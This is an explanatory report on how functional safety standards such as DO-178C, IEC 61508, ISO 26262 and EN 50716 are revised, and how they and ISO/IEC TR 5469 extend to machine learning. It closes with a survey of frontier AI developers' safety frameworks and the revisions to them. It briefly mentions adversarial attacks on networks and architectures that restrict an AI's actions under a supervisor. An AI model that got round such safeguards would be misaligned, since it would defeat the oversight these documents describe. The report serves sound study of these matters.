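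A draft must meet two conditions in each vote. At least two-thirds of the votes from participating countries (those that have undertaken to work on the subject) must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. Abstentions do not count. If 24 participating countries vote and no others do, seven votes against are enough to stop the draft, even though the other 17 are more than two-thirds. Because one disputed clause can block the whole edition, committee members have a reason to leave it out.

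RTCA's committees consist of volunteers from companies and agencies instead of national delegations. A committee invites comments on its draft, resolves them and approves the text at a plenary meeting. RTCA's Program Management Committee then decides whether to publish it. That committee also approves the terms of reference, which set out what each drafting committee may work on.

RTCA aims for consensus, which need not mean that everyone agrees. In a mailing-list message, *Collected stopgap measures*, Squair (2018) describes a sketch at the front of DO-178C titled "consensus", which shows the delegates voting with about half of the hands raised.

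### Questions, technology and new users

Questions about DO-178B had accumulated for twelve years before work on DO-178C began. A joint committee answered many of them in a companion document, DO-248B, which could clarify the standard but not add to it. Regulators published their own interpretations in FAA orders, papers from an international group of certification authorities, and documents for individual projects. According to Pothon, one goal of the revision was to combine this material in a single text that industry and regulators had agreed on.

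New technology added to the pressure for revision. In autumn 2004 RTCA invited US and European software experts to a three-day meeting, where they concluded that DO-178B needed an update. Watrous (2005), then RTCA's president, explained in *Perspectives* that the standard offered little guidance on model-based design, so the FAA had to judge each such project separately.

A standard may also need revision because new users want to use it. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 added trucks, buses and motorcycles, with a separate part for motorcycles. A car driver can often correct a sudden jerk of the brakes that would throw a motorcyclist off, so engineers could not simply reuse their judgements about cars.

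Drone developers had a similar problem with DO-178C. In 2019, RTCA and EUROCAE asked a joint forum of software specialists whether the standard suited these developers. The forum's answer led to new guidance rather than a new edition, according to RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 240 Aviation Software Standards* (2024).

### Whether accidents drive revisions

The committees' own records give little support to the common belief that accidents drive revisions of safety standards, at least for DO-178, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262. Neither Watrous's reasons for updating DO-178B nor the goals that Pothon lists include an accident. EASA's *Amendment 10 to AMC-20* (2013), which adopted DO-178C in Europe, describes the matter as a "technological development issue", though this may be only an administrative category. The main reasons for revising ISO 26262 were experience with the first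 edition, new types of vehicle, semiconductors, and systems that must keep working after a fault.

The clean accident record that Daniels and Tudor found for aircraft software also gave the committee little to respond to. *A small taste of what we're up against* (Daniels, 2018) mentions 15 incidents in which software played some part and explains that most such incidents came from faulty requirements. In 1993, for example, an Airbus A320 ran off the runway at Warsaw after its software delayed the braking devices. The software was following its requirements, because the sensors did not yet show the aircraft firmly on the ground. Lessons from such incidents belong mainly in the documents on aircraft systems, a subject DO-178 leaves to others.

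Accident investigators also cannot make a committee act. In early 2026 the NTSB sent recommendations to RTCA, which is now an independent standards body and no longer a federal advisory committee. RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2026) records that RTCA is therefore not required to respond, but that it intended to reply promptly, citing the status of its standard for a collision-avoidance system.

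Accidents affect laws and regulators faster than they affect standards. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law and the FAA ordered design changes within two years, while DO-178C stayed the same. Accidents may also influence committee members without appearing in the official reasons for a revision. Elliott, who worked on DO-178C, opened his 2011 talk about it with the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket and labelled the software error behind it "what we're trying to avoid".

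### The terms of reference for DO-178C

The DO-178C committee received its terms of reference in December 2004 and first met in March 2005. One of its fourteen tasks was to go through a spreadsheet of known issues compiled by a smaller group of experts and decide if, where and how to address each one. This tied the work to problems people had met in practice, and members could add only other problems that someone had noticed.

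An early version of the committee's directives also told members to "strive to minimize changes to the existing text", including the objectives, activities, software levels and structure. Ferrell, who had helped draft the committee's terms, later wrote in *Perspectives* (2008) that he and his colleagues had "naively thought" a minimal update and a few supplements would be enough.

The early directive made it hard to justify rewriting a long passage, even one badly out of date. After many procedural discussions, the committee reworded it. Members were now to make the changes needed to address current practice and emerging trends and to let the standard adapt to new technology, while keeping it backward compatible with DO-178B. A member could then justify a long rewrite by showing that practice had changed.

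Other directives still discouraged changes to the old text. Members had to consider the cost to industry, show a documented need for each change, and first try to resolve an issue through the supporting documents. If they wanted to change the number of software levels, they had to tell the committee's governing body early and substantiate the need.

The overall aim was to improve the standard "without raising the bar". Pothon explains that DO-178B already struck an appropriate balance between the effort of compliance and the confidence it gave, so compliance did not need to be harder. According to AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?*, the committee did not want to make certification easier either.

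Such a rule mainly keeps out new safeguards for established methods. Suppose members had evidence that tests at level B often miss faults such as a program that ignores the stop button. Requiring MC/DC, the strict coverage measure, at level B as well as level A would catch many of them, but it would also give every level B project more work. The rule would therefore count heavily against the proposal, however many faults it might prevent. It did not hinder correcting an error or explaining how to use a new method. The rule was also meant to avoid making certification easier, so it was equally hard to remove an objective that took a lot of work and did little good.

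The rule depends on the claim that the balance was right, which nobody had measured. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, noted that there was no public data on the defect rates of software at the different levels. He cited one study, by Andy German, in which automated code analysis found no significant difference in anomalies between level A and level B software. This is a single result, and the analysis may have missed the faults that level A's extra work prevents, but it does not suggest that the committee could assume the balance was right.

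The amount of work changed anyway. The FAA guide for its own engineers sorts the revisions by their effect on project reviews. Most are "moderate", meaning the basic concepts stay the same but the engineers have to check additional things. Clarifying an obscure duty also means more work for any developer who had overlooked it.

### Who sits on the committees

Most committee members work for companies that the standard will affect. In 2024 the two chairs of RTCA's aviation software committee came from Collins Aerospace and Belcan, and its secretary came from Boeing. The FAA also had a representative. RTCA's management committee includes members from Boeing, Honeywell, Garmin, a pilots' union and the FAA. The 61508 Association, whose members are companies, says it is one of the bodies that nominate people to the committee responsible for Britain's contribution to IEC 61508.

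These people know how engineers build the systems, which regulators often don't, but they also have something to gain or lose. Under the model-based supplement to DO-178C, for example, the results of some tools can replace work that developers would otherwise do by hand, so a toolmaker has a commercial interest in which results count. In *DO-178C: What's Next?* (2012), the journalist Charlotte Adams reported complaints about tool vendors' influence on that supplement and quoted a participant who "did not see FAA exercise a lot of control". The FAA told her that it was working on these concerns and intended to treat all applicants equally.

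Managers can also overrule a committee's vote. Ferrell reports that the DO-178C plenary repeatedly voted to merge the standard with DO-278, its counterpart for ground systems such as air traffic control, but the management committee overruled it at the urging of the plenary's chair. According to Ferrell, the FAA's voting members argued that suppliers of ground and space systems were less mature and might not be able to meet the stricter objectives for aircraft. He objected that less mature suppliers need stricter rules. Another reason, according to Pothon, is that some industry representatives feared side effects on projects already using DO-278.

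Ladkin sees similar pressures at the IEC. He blames the poor treatment of cybersecurity partly on large companies "manoeuvring" around responsibility and liability. He lost the argument over cybersecurity in IEC 61508, so his account is not neutral, but companies do have a reason to resist requirements they will have to meet.

### Documents between editions

Committees and regulators publish shorter documents between editions. DO-278 began this way in 2002, because ground systems needed their own guidance, particularly on off-the-shelf software, and nobody was revising DO-178B at the time. ISO also published an interim specification on the safety of the intended functionality in 2019 and replaced it with a full standard three years later.

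An interim document can correct a mistake in a standard without removing it from the standard's text. DO-178B told developers to ensure that "partitioning breaches are prevented or isolated". Partitioning keeps programs on the same computer from interfering with one another, and the words "or isolated" wrongly implied that some breaches were acceptable. DO-248B recommended deleting them, but they stayed in the main standard until 2011, so a developer who had not read DO-248B could still rely on them.

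Regulators' papers for individual projects can stay in use for years too. The FAA and EASA retired three sets of them, including one on model-based development, only when a joint update of their guidance covered the same topics. FAA's *Software Guidance Harmonization* shows that the agency approved its version in July 2017 but waited to publish it until EASA had approved the European one. Both came out that October.

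The joint forum that considered drones also publishes topic papers, which answer questions on subjects such as compilers and operating systems. RTCA lists several that began as questions from drone developers. The same developers' concerns prompted the supplement on off-the-shelf and open-source software. RTCA split the supplement into two releases so that part of it would be ready sooner, with levels C and D first and levels A and B to follow. The terms of reference rule out anything that would require changes to completed or current projects.

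The committee had more trouble deciding how service history, or past use, might show that software is safe enough. Its members could not agree on every point, so the 2024 terms called for a separate report on where they agreed, where they disagreed, and what information might settle the disputes.

These documents help projects that can't wait for a new edition, but they also reduce the pressure to produce one. In May 2011, before DO-178C was finished, Elliott noted "rumblings" about a DO-178D. In December 2025 the joint committee reported which documents in the DO-178C family it would update (EUROCAE, *Report on plans for deliverables and future work*, 2025). EUROCAE's page for its half of the committee, *WG-117*, lists new versions of the tool qualification document and the supporting information for June 2029, and of the model-based supplement for June 2030. It does not list the main standard,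 whose text will be more than 18 years old by June 2030. These dates may slip, since RTCA published only 18 of the 27 documents it expected to in 2025.

### Old software under old editions

A new edition does not by itself oblige companies to redo approved software. The FAA sets out the rules in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). Suppose a company wrote the software for a cockpit display under DO-178A, at Level 2, and wants to put the display in a new type of aircraft. The FAA accepts DO-178A Level 2 as equivalent to levels B, C and D. If the new aircraft needs level B, the original approval can stand as long as the company changes nothing and the software has no unresolved safety problems from earlier use. If the new aircraft needs level A, the company must bring the software and its development processes up to DO-178C.

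The company may even modify the display under DO-178A, but it must have kept the original plans and development environment in working order, and it may not claim that the result satisfies DO-178C. It may use model-based, object-oriented or formal methods only if the FAA accepted its process for them on an earlier project.

Companies may also write new software with their DO-178B processes if they have used those processes before on certified software of at least the same level, with no known deficiencies and no significant changes since. A text from 1992 can therefore still apply to new aircraft software.

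The FAA makes an exception for configuration data, such as a file that holds a pressure limit. A company without an accepted process for such data must set one up under DO-178C, even if it uses an older edition for the rest of the software. The rule applies the new edition where older ones gave little guidance, and it lets companies keep processes that are already accepted.

### The case for slow change

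The history of DO-178A gives some support to caution about revising quickly. It came only three years after DO-178 and added rigorous requirements for processes and documents. According to Elliott, many companies were starting to make avionics with software and did not understand how to satisfy DO-178A, and entire projects failed because applicants and regulators could not agree. Inexperience may have mattered more than the speed of the revision, but even experienced companies and regulators need time to learn a new text.

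An aircraft project can take many years, so a company may start under one edition and finish under the next. If the new edition requires evidence that the company should have collected at the start, it may have to repeat work on software that has no faults. Engineers, regulators and toolmakers also have to learn the new rules, and can make mistakes while learning them.

Daniels also argues that because nobody knows exactly why DO-178B worked so well, a committee that removes an objective to save money might remove the one that prevented accidents. This is a strong argument against removing objectives but a much weaker one against adding them.

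Conditions in an industry can also change while a standard's text stays the same. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) considers why the approach worked, and Daniels quotes Rushby's suggestion that the industry's safety culture, experience and conservatism may have contributed. Rushby worried that outsourcing was reducing some of these. If he is right, the same objectives could give less protection than they used to, and a committee that judges them by their past record would notice too late.

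### What revision histories leave out

Comparing editions of a standard shows only the gaps that the committee agreed to close. LDRA reports that the committee revising DO-254, the standard for aircraft electronic hardware, sets aside any subject on which it cannot reach consensus and has deferred cybersecurity to a later revision. Someone who compared only the old and new texts could easily conclude that nobody had raised cybersecurity.

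The DO-178C committee was told to try resolving problems in the supporting documents first, so a comparison of DO-178B with DO-178C misses whatever the committee settled in DO-248C. Other problems remain in DO-178C. Pothon points out that it still uses "compiling, linking and loading data" for both the instructions given to the tools and the tools' output.

The people who write these histories have usually taken part in the revision or have products to sell. Pothon is a consultant, and reviewers from Airbus and the toolmaker AdaCore contributed to his paper. Such writers know the reasons for the changes better than outsiders do, but they have little reason to say much about proposals that failed. *Progress Report on Some Proposed Upgrades* (Jaffe, Busser and colleagues, 2008) described a more fundamental change than the one RTCA published, and DO-178C does not mention that proposal.

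Hindsight also distorts how we judge early standards. Suppose a committee in 1990 could think of 100 possible gaps in its draft, and five of them later caused trouble. Anyone who reads the next edition sees those five and may wonder how the committee missed them. At the time, they looked much like the other 95, and dealing with all 100 might have made the standard too expensive to use. To judge the committee fairly, we would need the full list, including the gaps that never caused trouble.

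Ferrell's article is a rare surviving example of such a worry. In 2008 he called the DO-178C committee "fundamentally broken" and warned that its products might be unusable, raise costs and harm safety. The committee finished three years later, and the FAA accepted the result in 2013. Ferrell contributed to the agency's guide to the changes.

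## Functional safety standards extended to AI

A revision can also leave a rule in place long after the technology it names has changed. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 Part 3 has a row for artificial intelligence in its software tables and rates it "not recommended" at every level above SIL 1. The committee was not referring to machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written rules, but many engineers read the row as a warning against it.

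### What the row was about

The row's full name is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, trace it to an entry in Part 7, the standard's overview of techniques. That entry describes programs that forecast faults, correct them and support maintenance, using rules that engineers can derive directly from the specification. The description fits the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s, which applied hand-written if-then rules. In the pressure vessel, such a program might detect that one of three sensors disagrees with the other two, diagnose drift, and recalibrate that sensor while the plant is running.

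The next row gives the same rating to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault. Braband, of Siemens, and Schäbe, of the certification company TÜV Rheinland, conclude that the IEC wanted to keep control systems from becoming unpredictable when something breaks. A neural network that recognises pedestrians does so in normal operation, not in response to a fault, so the row does not literally cover it.

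The standard is inconsistent even about the older technique. *AI at work* (2021), which looks at technical standards for AI in workplaces, points out that the standard describes AI as a very efficient way to handle faults in Part 7 but advises against it from SIL 2 upwards in the Part 3 table. At SIL 1, the table gives no recommendation either way.

The broader reading still has some justification. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) lists the properties that the IEC thought AI might harm, including correctness with respect to the specification, understandability, predictable behaviour and a design that engineers can verify and test. A neural network threatens all of these at least as much as an expert system does, so the reasons for the row also apply to machine learning, even though applying it there stretches its wording.

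"Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, because a developer may still use the technique after justifying it and agreeing it with the assessor. Few suppliers want to make that case, and the standards derived from IEC 61508 have spread the row's influence to other industries. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* describes the ones for trains, machinery and the process industry as equally rigid. It also lists DO-178C among the standards that ban AI at high levels, which is misleading because DO-178C does not rate techniques. The difficulty with using AI under DO-178C is meeting its objectives. The paper describes ISO 26262 as the only safety standard that allows AI, on the grounds that it does not mention the subject. That reading is generous, since a car maker who uses a neural network still has to meet all the other requirements.

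### The third edition

For much of the latest revision of IEC 61508, the committee did not plan to address AI. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, the German commission that represents workplace safety in standards work, reported that the standard contained no usable information on AI and that the revision was not meant to add any. By February 2025, the draft had a scope item on AI.

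The draft avoids the term "artificial intelligence" where it can and refers to three classes of software technology. Engineers can develop and check Class I software with existing functional safety standards. For Class II, they can identify extra methods that make up for what those standards lack. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. According to BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the draft of Part 1 applies to Class I directly and to Class II in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. A note allows SILs for the hardware that runs software of any class. A company could therefore correctly advertise a SIL 3 chip for running a Class III network, even though nobody could justify any SIL for the network.

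The drafts of the different parts did not quite match. The scope of Part 3, in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, says the document applies to Class I, then names Classes II and III without saying whether it applies to them.

The final text of Part 1 covers AI, like security and human factors, only through requirements in the hazard and risk analysis. The old row has probably survived, because Genorma lists ten main changes to Part 3 and two to Part 7, and none concerns the row or the entry that explains it. Such lists leave out small edits, so the wording may still have changed.

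The third edition also has guidance on "data driven systems", a term easily mistaken for machine learning. The 2025 draft called the relevant annex "Guidance for systems configured by application data" (IEC). It distinguished systems by how much their users could change, from choosing settings in a device with fixed functions to writing programs for one with open functions. The controller that reads its pressure limit from a file is one of these systems. The final text gives data-driven systems their own annex, but the list of changes does not connect them with AI.

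### The railway amendment

EN 50716, the 2023 European standard for railway software, has its own row on AI, labelled "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" with no mention of fault correction. The broader label extended a rule about one use of AI to the whole field, just as suppliers were starting to use AI tools to write and test software. Some suppliers took the row to cover those tools too.

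CENELEC, the European body for electrotechnical standards, circulated a draft amendment in April 2026 to correct such misunderstandings. National committees had until 26 June to comment, and iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a catalogue entry with part of the text, lists April 2027 as the forecast publication date. According to the draft, the table is for designing the architecture of software that runs on the railway. The table does not directly apply to support tools or to producing application data or source code.

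The foreword states that the amendment adds no technical requirements. The committee considered standards for verifying AI too immature to justify relaxing the row, so it left the rating unchanged and limited the amendment to notes, clarifications and a longer annex.

The clarification may still change practice a good deal. Under the broad reading, a company that let a language model draft code for a signalling system was using a technique that the standard advised against. Under the amended text, the company is using a support tool and must follow the rules for that tool's class. Class T1 tools cannot affect the program, T2 tools could miss an error, and T3 tools could insert one. A language model that writes code belongs in T3, and its output also has to pass the same reviews and tests as code from a person.

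New draft guidance on tools recommends recording the versions of models, data and outside services, and keeping local copies where the vendor may withdraw the tool. These steps address a problem that ordinary compilers rarely cause. If engineers generate a routine with a cloud service in March and have to correct it in September, the vendor may have replaced the model in between. The same request would then produce different code, and nobody could reconstruct how the original was generated.

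The longer annex covers generative AI, with examples such as writing code from a specification or test cases from requirements. Its topics include checking the output, the checkers' competence, and the independence of roles. Independence matters for models as for people, because a model that misreads a requirement may get both the code and the tests wrong.

### Why machine learning does not fit the method

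CENELEC's annex also explains why the committee kept the row for software that runs on the railway. The ordinary method depends on tracing every requirement to the code. In the pressure vessel's program, a reviewer can start from the requirement to close the valve at 10 bar and find the line that contains the number 10.

A neural network has no such line. Its behaviour depends on thousands or billions of weights, which are numbers that a training program adjusts until the network's answers fit the examples. No single weight corresponds to the limit. If a test shows that the valve closes too late in some conditions, the engineers add examples and train the network again, which changes most of the weights and may alter the behaviour in conditions they had already tested.

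Test coverage fails for a related reason. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, whatever the weights are, so a single test may execute every line while providing almost no evidence of safety. Engineers could instead measure which combinations of the network's units have been active during testing. But in a common design each unit is either on or off for a given input, so a small network with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, more than 10³⁰. Nobody can test them all, and no one has shown which subset would be enough.

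CENELEC names four difficulties that it is not confident anyone can yet solve:

- making the training data complete and accurate enough;
- verifying a trained network whose structure engineers cannot analyse;
- confirming that the network learned the intended function, since people use machine learning precisely because it handles cases they did not define;
- coping with adversarial attacks, in which small changes to an input produce a wrong answer.

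The first of these resembles the hunt for unknown scenarios in SOTIF. Engineers use machine learning when they cannot write the requirements as a truth table, so they have no list to check the data against.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* adds that such components have probabilistic requirements, which functional safety standards hardly allow for, and that no standard process controls the risks of training and retraining. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) describes a further danger of retraining. Most new examples show common situations, so the network may get better at those while getting worse at rare ones. Engineers' tests from before the update also no longer describe the network in service.

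### The techniques that still apply

Some of the old method still applies because a neural network is only one part of a larger software system. The railway annex treats building the model and the training algorithm as conventional software engineering, which should follow the standard's ordinary rules for the relevant SIL. The same goes for the platform that runs the trained network.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence*, published in January 2024, applies this classification layer by layer. The libraries and compiled code at the bottom belong in Class I, and engineers can review them with IEC 61508 Part 3. The trained network at the top belongs in Class II or III. A thirteen-page annex examines how far Part 3's techniques apply to each element.

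In 2018 Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki reviewed each software requirement in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. They assessed which ones could apply to networks trained on labelled examples and proposed new requirements for the gaps. Such a review is useful, but the techniques that carry over best are the ones for ordinary code, so a supplier could follow all of them and still have a network that does not recognise people crossing away from a crosswalk.

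*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that choosing measures from a list according to the SIL can hardly work for machine learning, and that developers should instead use an assurance case to argue that their chosen measures are sufficient for their system. This proposal was discussed at a workshop with experts from industry, accident insurers and standards committees. Guidance from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), likewise expects "alternative safety arguments" to cover the gap between AI methods and those that the standards recommend. It warns that following the guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

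An assurance case suits unfamiliar technology because it requires the developer to state what the evidence is supposed to prove. It also relies much more on the assessor's judgment, because the assessor can no longer check the work against a list, and few assessors have yet seen many such arguments about neural networks.

### Counting a network's mistakes as random failures

Braband and Schäbe propose keeping the SIL and treating a network as a statistical model whose wrong answers occur at some rate. The network would get part of the SIL's budget for random failures.

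They illustrate this with a program that sorts objects into two groups by a single measurement. The same calculation works for a monitor that must stop a pump when a bearing is failing. Suppose vibration readings average 10 for healthy pumps and 16 for failing ones, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the monitor stops the pump at any reading above 12, it misses a failing bearing only when the reading is at least four standard deviations below the failing average, which happens about once in 31,600 cases. It also stops the pump on about one healthy reading in 44. A SIL 3 function may fail on up to one demand in 1,000, so the misses take up about 3% of that limit and leave the rest for failures of the sensor and the switch.

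The engineers have to estimate the average of 16 from recordings, though. If they have only 20 recordings of failing bearings, the true average could easily be 15.55. The monitor would then miss one failing bearing in 5,200, six times as many as they calculated. Braband and Schäbe therefore want confidence limits on everything a system learns from data.

They call their example academic because it assumes that the shape of the distribution is known. To show what can go wrong when it isn't, they use four data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. All four have the same averages, spread and best-fitting line to two decimal places, but only one looks like a line with some scatter. Another follows a curve, and in a third, a single point determines the slope. An engineer who checked only the summary figures would accept the same line for all four.

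A budget for random failures also overlooks that a network's mistakes are systematic. If a network fails to recognise a person in a wheelchair, a second copy in the same car will fail at the same moment, and the copies in every other car of that model will make the same mistake. The calculation can therefore be right about one system's error rate and still badly overestimate the benefit of redundancy.

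Braband and Schäbe want assessors to examine the model itself rather than rely on the calculation alone. They expect this examination to be harder for more flexible models. They reject operating experience as a shortcut because, as usual, it would require too many failure-free hours.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440

The joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI developed TR 5469 with experts from the committee responsible for IEC 61508. TR 5469 is purely informative, but Ladkin points out that courts may disregard this because they treat such documents as evidence of what the profession considers good practice.

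The report combines the three technology classes with a scale of usage levels, which depend on where the AI is and what it can affect. The full text, which India's standards bureau has adopted (BIS, 2024), defines the levels as follows, and the examples apply them to the pressure vessel.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network decides when to close the valve |
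| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network checks whether a sensor is drifting |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool generates part of the shutdown program |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A tool helps to write a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network runs the process, and so changes how often the pressure climbs |
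| D | Outside the safety function and kept separate from it | A network on an isolated computer forecasts sales |

At level D, the existing standards are enough for every class of AI. At the other levels, Class II needs additional requirements, and the report offers none for Class III because no suitable set of methods was known when ISO and the IEC published it. Except at level D, the scheme also assumes that the network stops learning before it goes into service.

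For Class II, engineers decide which properties each of three stages should have: acquiring data, training, and producing outputs. They choose methods that support those properties and set criteria for accepting the results. An overall argument, which may be an assurance case, then has to connect these criteria with the ordinary limits on risk.

The report also describes architectures that limit what the AI can do, rather than relying on proof that it is correct. *AI and Functional safety*, a slide presentation by Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), adapts one of them. The trained network proposes an action, simpler logic restricts the action to safe limits, and a supervisor (human or technical) can switch to a backup system. In the pressure vessel, a network might control the feed to get the most out of the reaction, while an ordinary program closes the valve at 10 bar regardless of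 the network's output.

This works well when engineers can define what is safe in terms that a simple program can measure. The simple program then provides most of the safety, and the old standards cover it. A car has no equivalent of the 10-bar limit. To stop the car whenever a pedestrian is in the way, a program must first recognise the pedestrian, which is the task the engineers needed the network for.

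Human supervision may not solve the problem either. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from an automated car because it is going slowly, not knowing that there is black ice on the road. Flehmig, a doctoral student in Trondheim, nevertheless proposes a human supervisor, mainly so that people will trust the system. In his design, a separate component monitors the network's inputs and performance for changes, and another retrains and retests the network under the supervisor's control.

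Lundteigen, a professor there, expects AI to become part of a safety function in process plants only in rare cases. She sees more immediate uses in supporting work, such as comparing a new hazard analysis with past ones or classifying failure reports. If she is right, level C and the development levels will matter more in these plants than A1.

ISO and the IEC are turning the report into a specification with requirements, TS 22440. It was still unfinished in the spring of 2026, when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples. The 2025 draft of the third edition of IEC 61508 relies on TS 22440 for everything in Class II. If that edition comes out first, it will depend on an unpublished document to cover Class II.

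### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin argues that TR 5469 does not describe some of the oldest uses of neural networks in safety-critical systems. In 1989 a DC-10 lost all its flight controls, and its crew steered it towards Sioux City by varying engine thrust. NASA later equipped a similar aircraft, an MD-11, so that pilots could use their normal controls while a neural network translated their inputs into engine thrust. Engineers had trained the network beforehand, but it also continued to adapt in flight, a technique control engineers call adaptive control. NASA then ran experiments on a modified F-15 fighter in the early 2000s.

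Ladkin quotes TR 5469 as dividing an AI system into a model, which holds knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model and its inputs to produce an output such as a prediction. He compares the model to an oracle that the algorithm consults. A program that uses a trained network to judge whether a medical scan looks abnormal fits this description.

The MD-11's control loop did not use an oracle. Its network issued commands, the aircraft moved, the sensors recorded the movement, and the result returned to the network as its next input. The quoted wording also compares the algorithm to a software library that has no functional safety role itself, whereas a wrong command from the MD-11's controller could have caused a crash.

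The difference affects the evidence as well as the diagrams. Engineers can test a scan reader on stored scans, because its output for one scan does not change the next. If a steering network steers a car 20 centimetres too far left, the next camera images come from a position that may be rare in the training data, and the next command may be worse. Tests on recorded journeys cannot show this, because the recording continues as though the network had steered correctly.

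Ladkin's argument that the difference between a prediction and a command is irreconcilable is weaker than his others, because the report mentions predictions only as an example, as he acknowledges. He also seems to have worked partly from a draft, and the published text addresses some of his criticism. It now describes a model and its parameters instead of an algorithm and a model, defines "AI model", and omits the claim about having no safety role from the passage he quoted. A note under the diagram of the three stages says the diagram omits the feedback loops of systems that "change the real-world situation".

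The note mentions the gap but does not fill it. Another reason the scheme would exclude the MD-11 is that its network kept learning in flight. Ladkin's main conclusion therefore holds for the published version, which offers little help to an engineer with an adaptive controller.

Ladkin suggests judging such systems by how precise the questions in their domain are, how accurate the answers are, and whether the system can produce a chain of reasoning for an answer. An adaptive controller has to be accurate for every input it may meet in operation. He leaves open how to turn these properties into a risk figure, which a functional safety standard would need.

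### Cars and aircraft

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its document on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. Like the first SOTIF document, it is a publicly available specification and not yet a full standard. It assumes that the car maker has already used ISO 26262 and SOTIF to decide what the vehicle must do, and has assigned some of those safety requirements to an AI component. The developer then has to show, with an assurance argument, that the data, training and tests are good enough to meet them. This approach depends heavily on the requirements the developer is given. For example, if nobody has specified that the car must recognise people away from crosswalks, the developer may not collect the data to teach it.

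In aviation, a joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on a process for approving machine learning in aircraft and ground systems, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The document was still a draft in 2025. The committee decided to start with networks that learn only before they enter service, the same restriction TR 5469 places on most uses. This again excludes the MD-11, but it gives the regulator a fixed product to approve. EASA's 2020 roadmap distinguishes AI that assists people, AI that collaborates with them and AI that operates autonomously.

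### Standards for the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those that serve as safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act states these requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

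The Commission asked CENELEC and its sister body CEN in May 2023 to write these standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Public comment on the first draft, which covers quality management, began in October 2025. The following month the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, partly because companies had no standards to follow. The duties would instead apply by December 2027, or by August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

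The delay shows a drawback of a law that depends on standards. The committee had about two years to agree on methods for a technology whose specialists still disagree about what test coverage means. By comparison, the DO-178C committee took seven years to revise a document that its industry already trusted.

Functional safety would join this system later. Myklebust's slides show a path from TR 5469 to TS 22440, then to a European standard with an annex linking its clauses to the law, and finally to the Official Journal. He expects certification bodies to start asking for the technical reports and specifications anyway, so companies may have to follow documents that are not yet binding under the law or IEC 61508.

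## AI developers' safety frameworks and their first revisions

Companies that build the most capable AI models have written frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will test those models and what they will do if the models become dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. By 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, which evaluates AI models.

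Most frameworks depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has to add stronger safeguards. Anthropic, for example, sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. It tests each new model for this ability. If the model has it, or if the tests cannot rule it out, Anthropic adds filters that block dangerous requests and protects the model's weights more strictly against theft.

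Anthropic (2026) calls the commitments in its safety framework "if-then" commitments. The company grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about future models. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it tracks.

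### The published versions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ends with a change log that goes back to 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind explained their changes in announcements and in the frameworks themselves. A dash in the table means the company announced no change of that kind.

| Version | Added | Removed or loosened | Reason given for loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | Safety levels; promise to pause if safeguards are not ready | — | — |
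| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; duty to argue that a model is far enough below each threshold | Full tests every six months, not three; fixed safety margin dropped | Rushed tests were worse; nobody could predict the margin reliably |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels |
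| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | — | Protection against all sophisticated insiders at ASL-3 | Theft by staff is not the main route to harm |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Risk reports, public goals, some external review | Promise to keep its own risk acceptable whatever others do | One company cannot control the total risk |
| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | Clearer thresholds; more power for the trust that oversees the company | — | — |
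| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Duty to disclose that a public report has redactions | Full reports go to at least 200 staff, not everyone with regular clearance | Sensitive information in a growing company |
| OpenAI 1, December 2023 | Four tracked dangers, including persuasion, each rated Low, Medium, High or Critical; safety drills | — | — |
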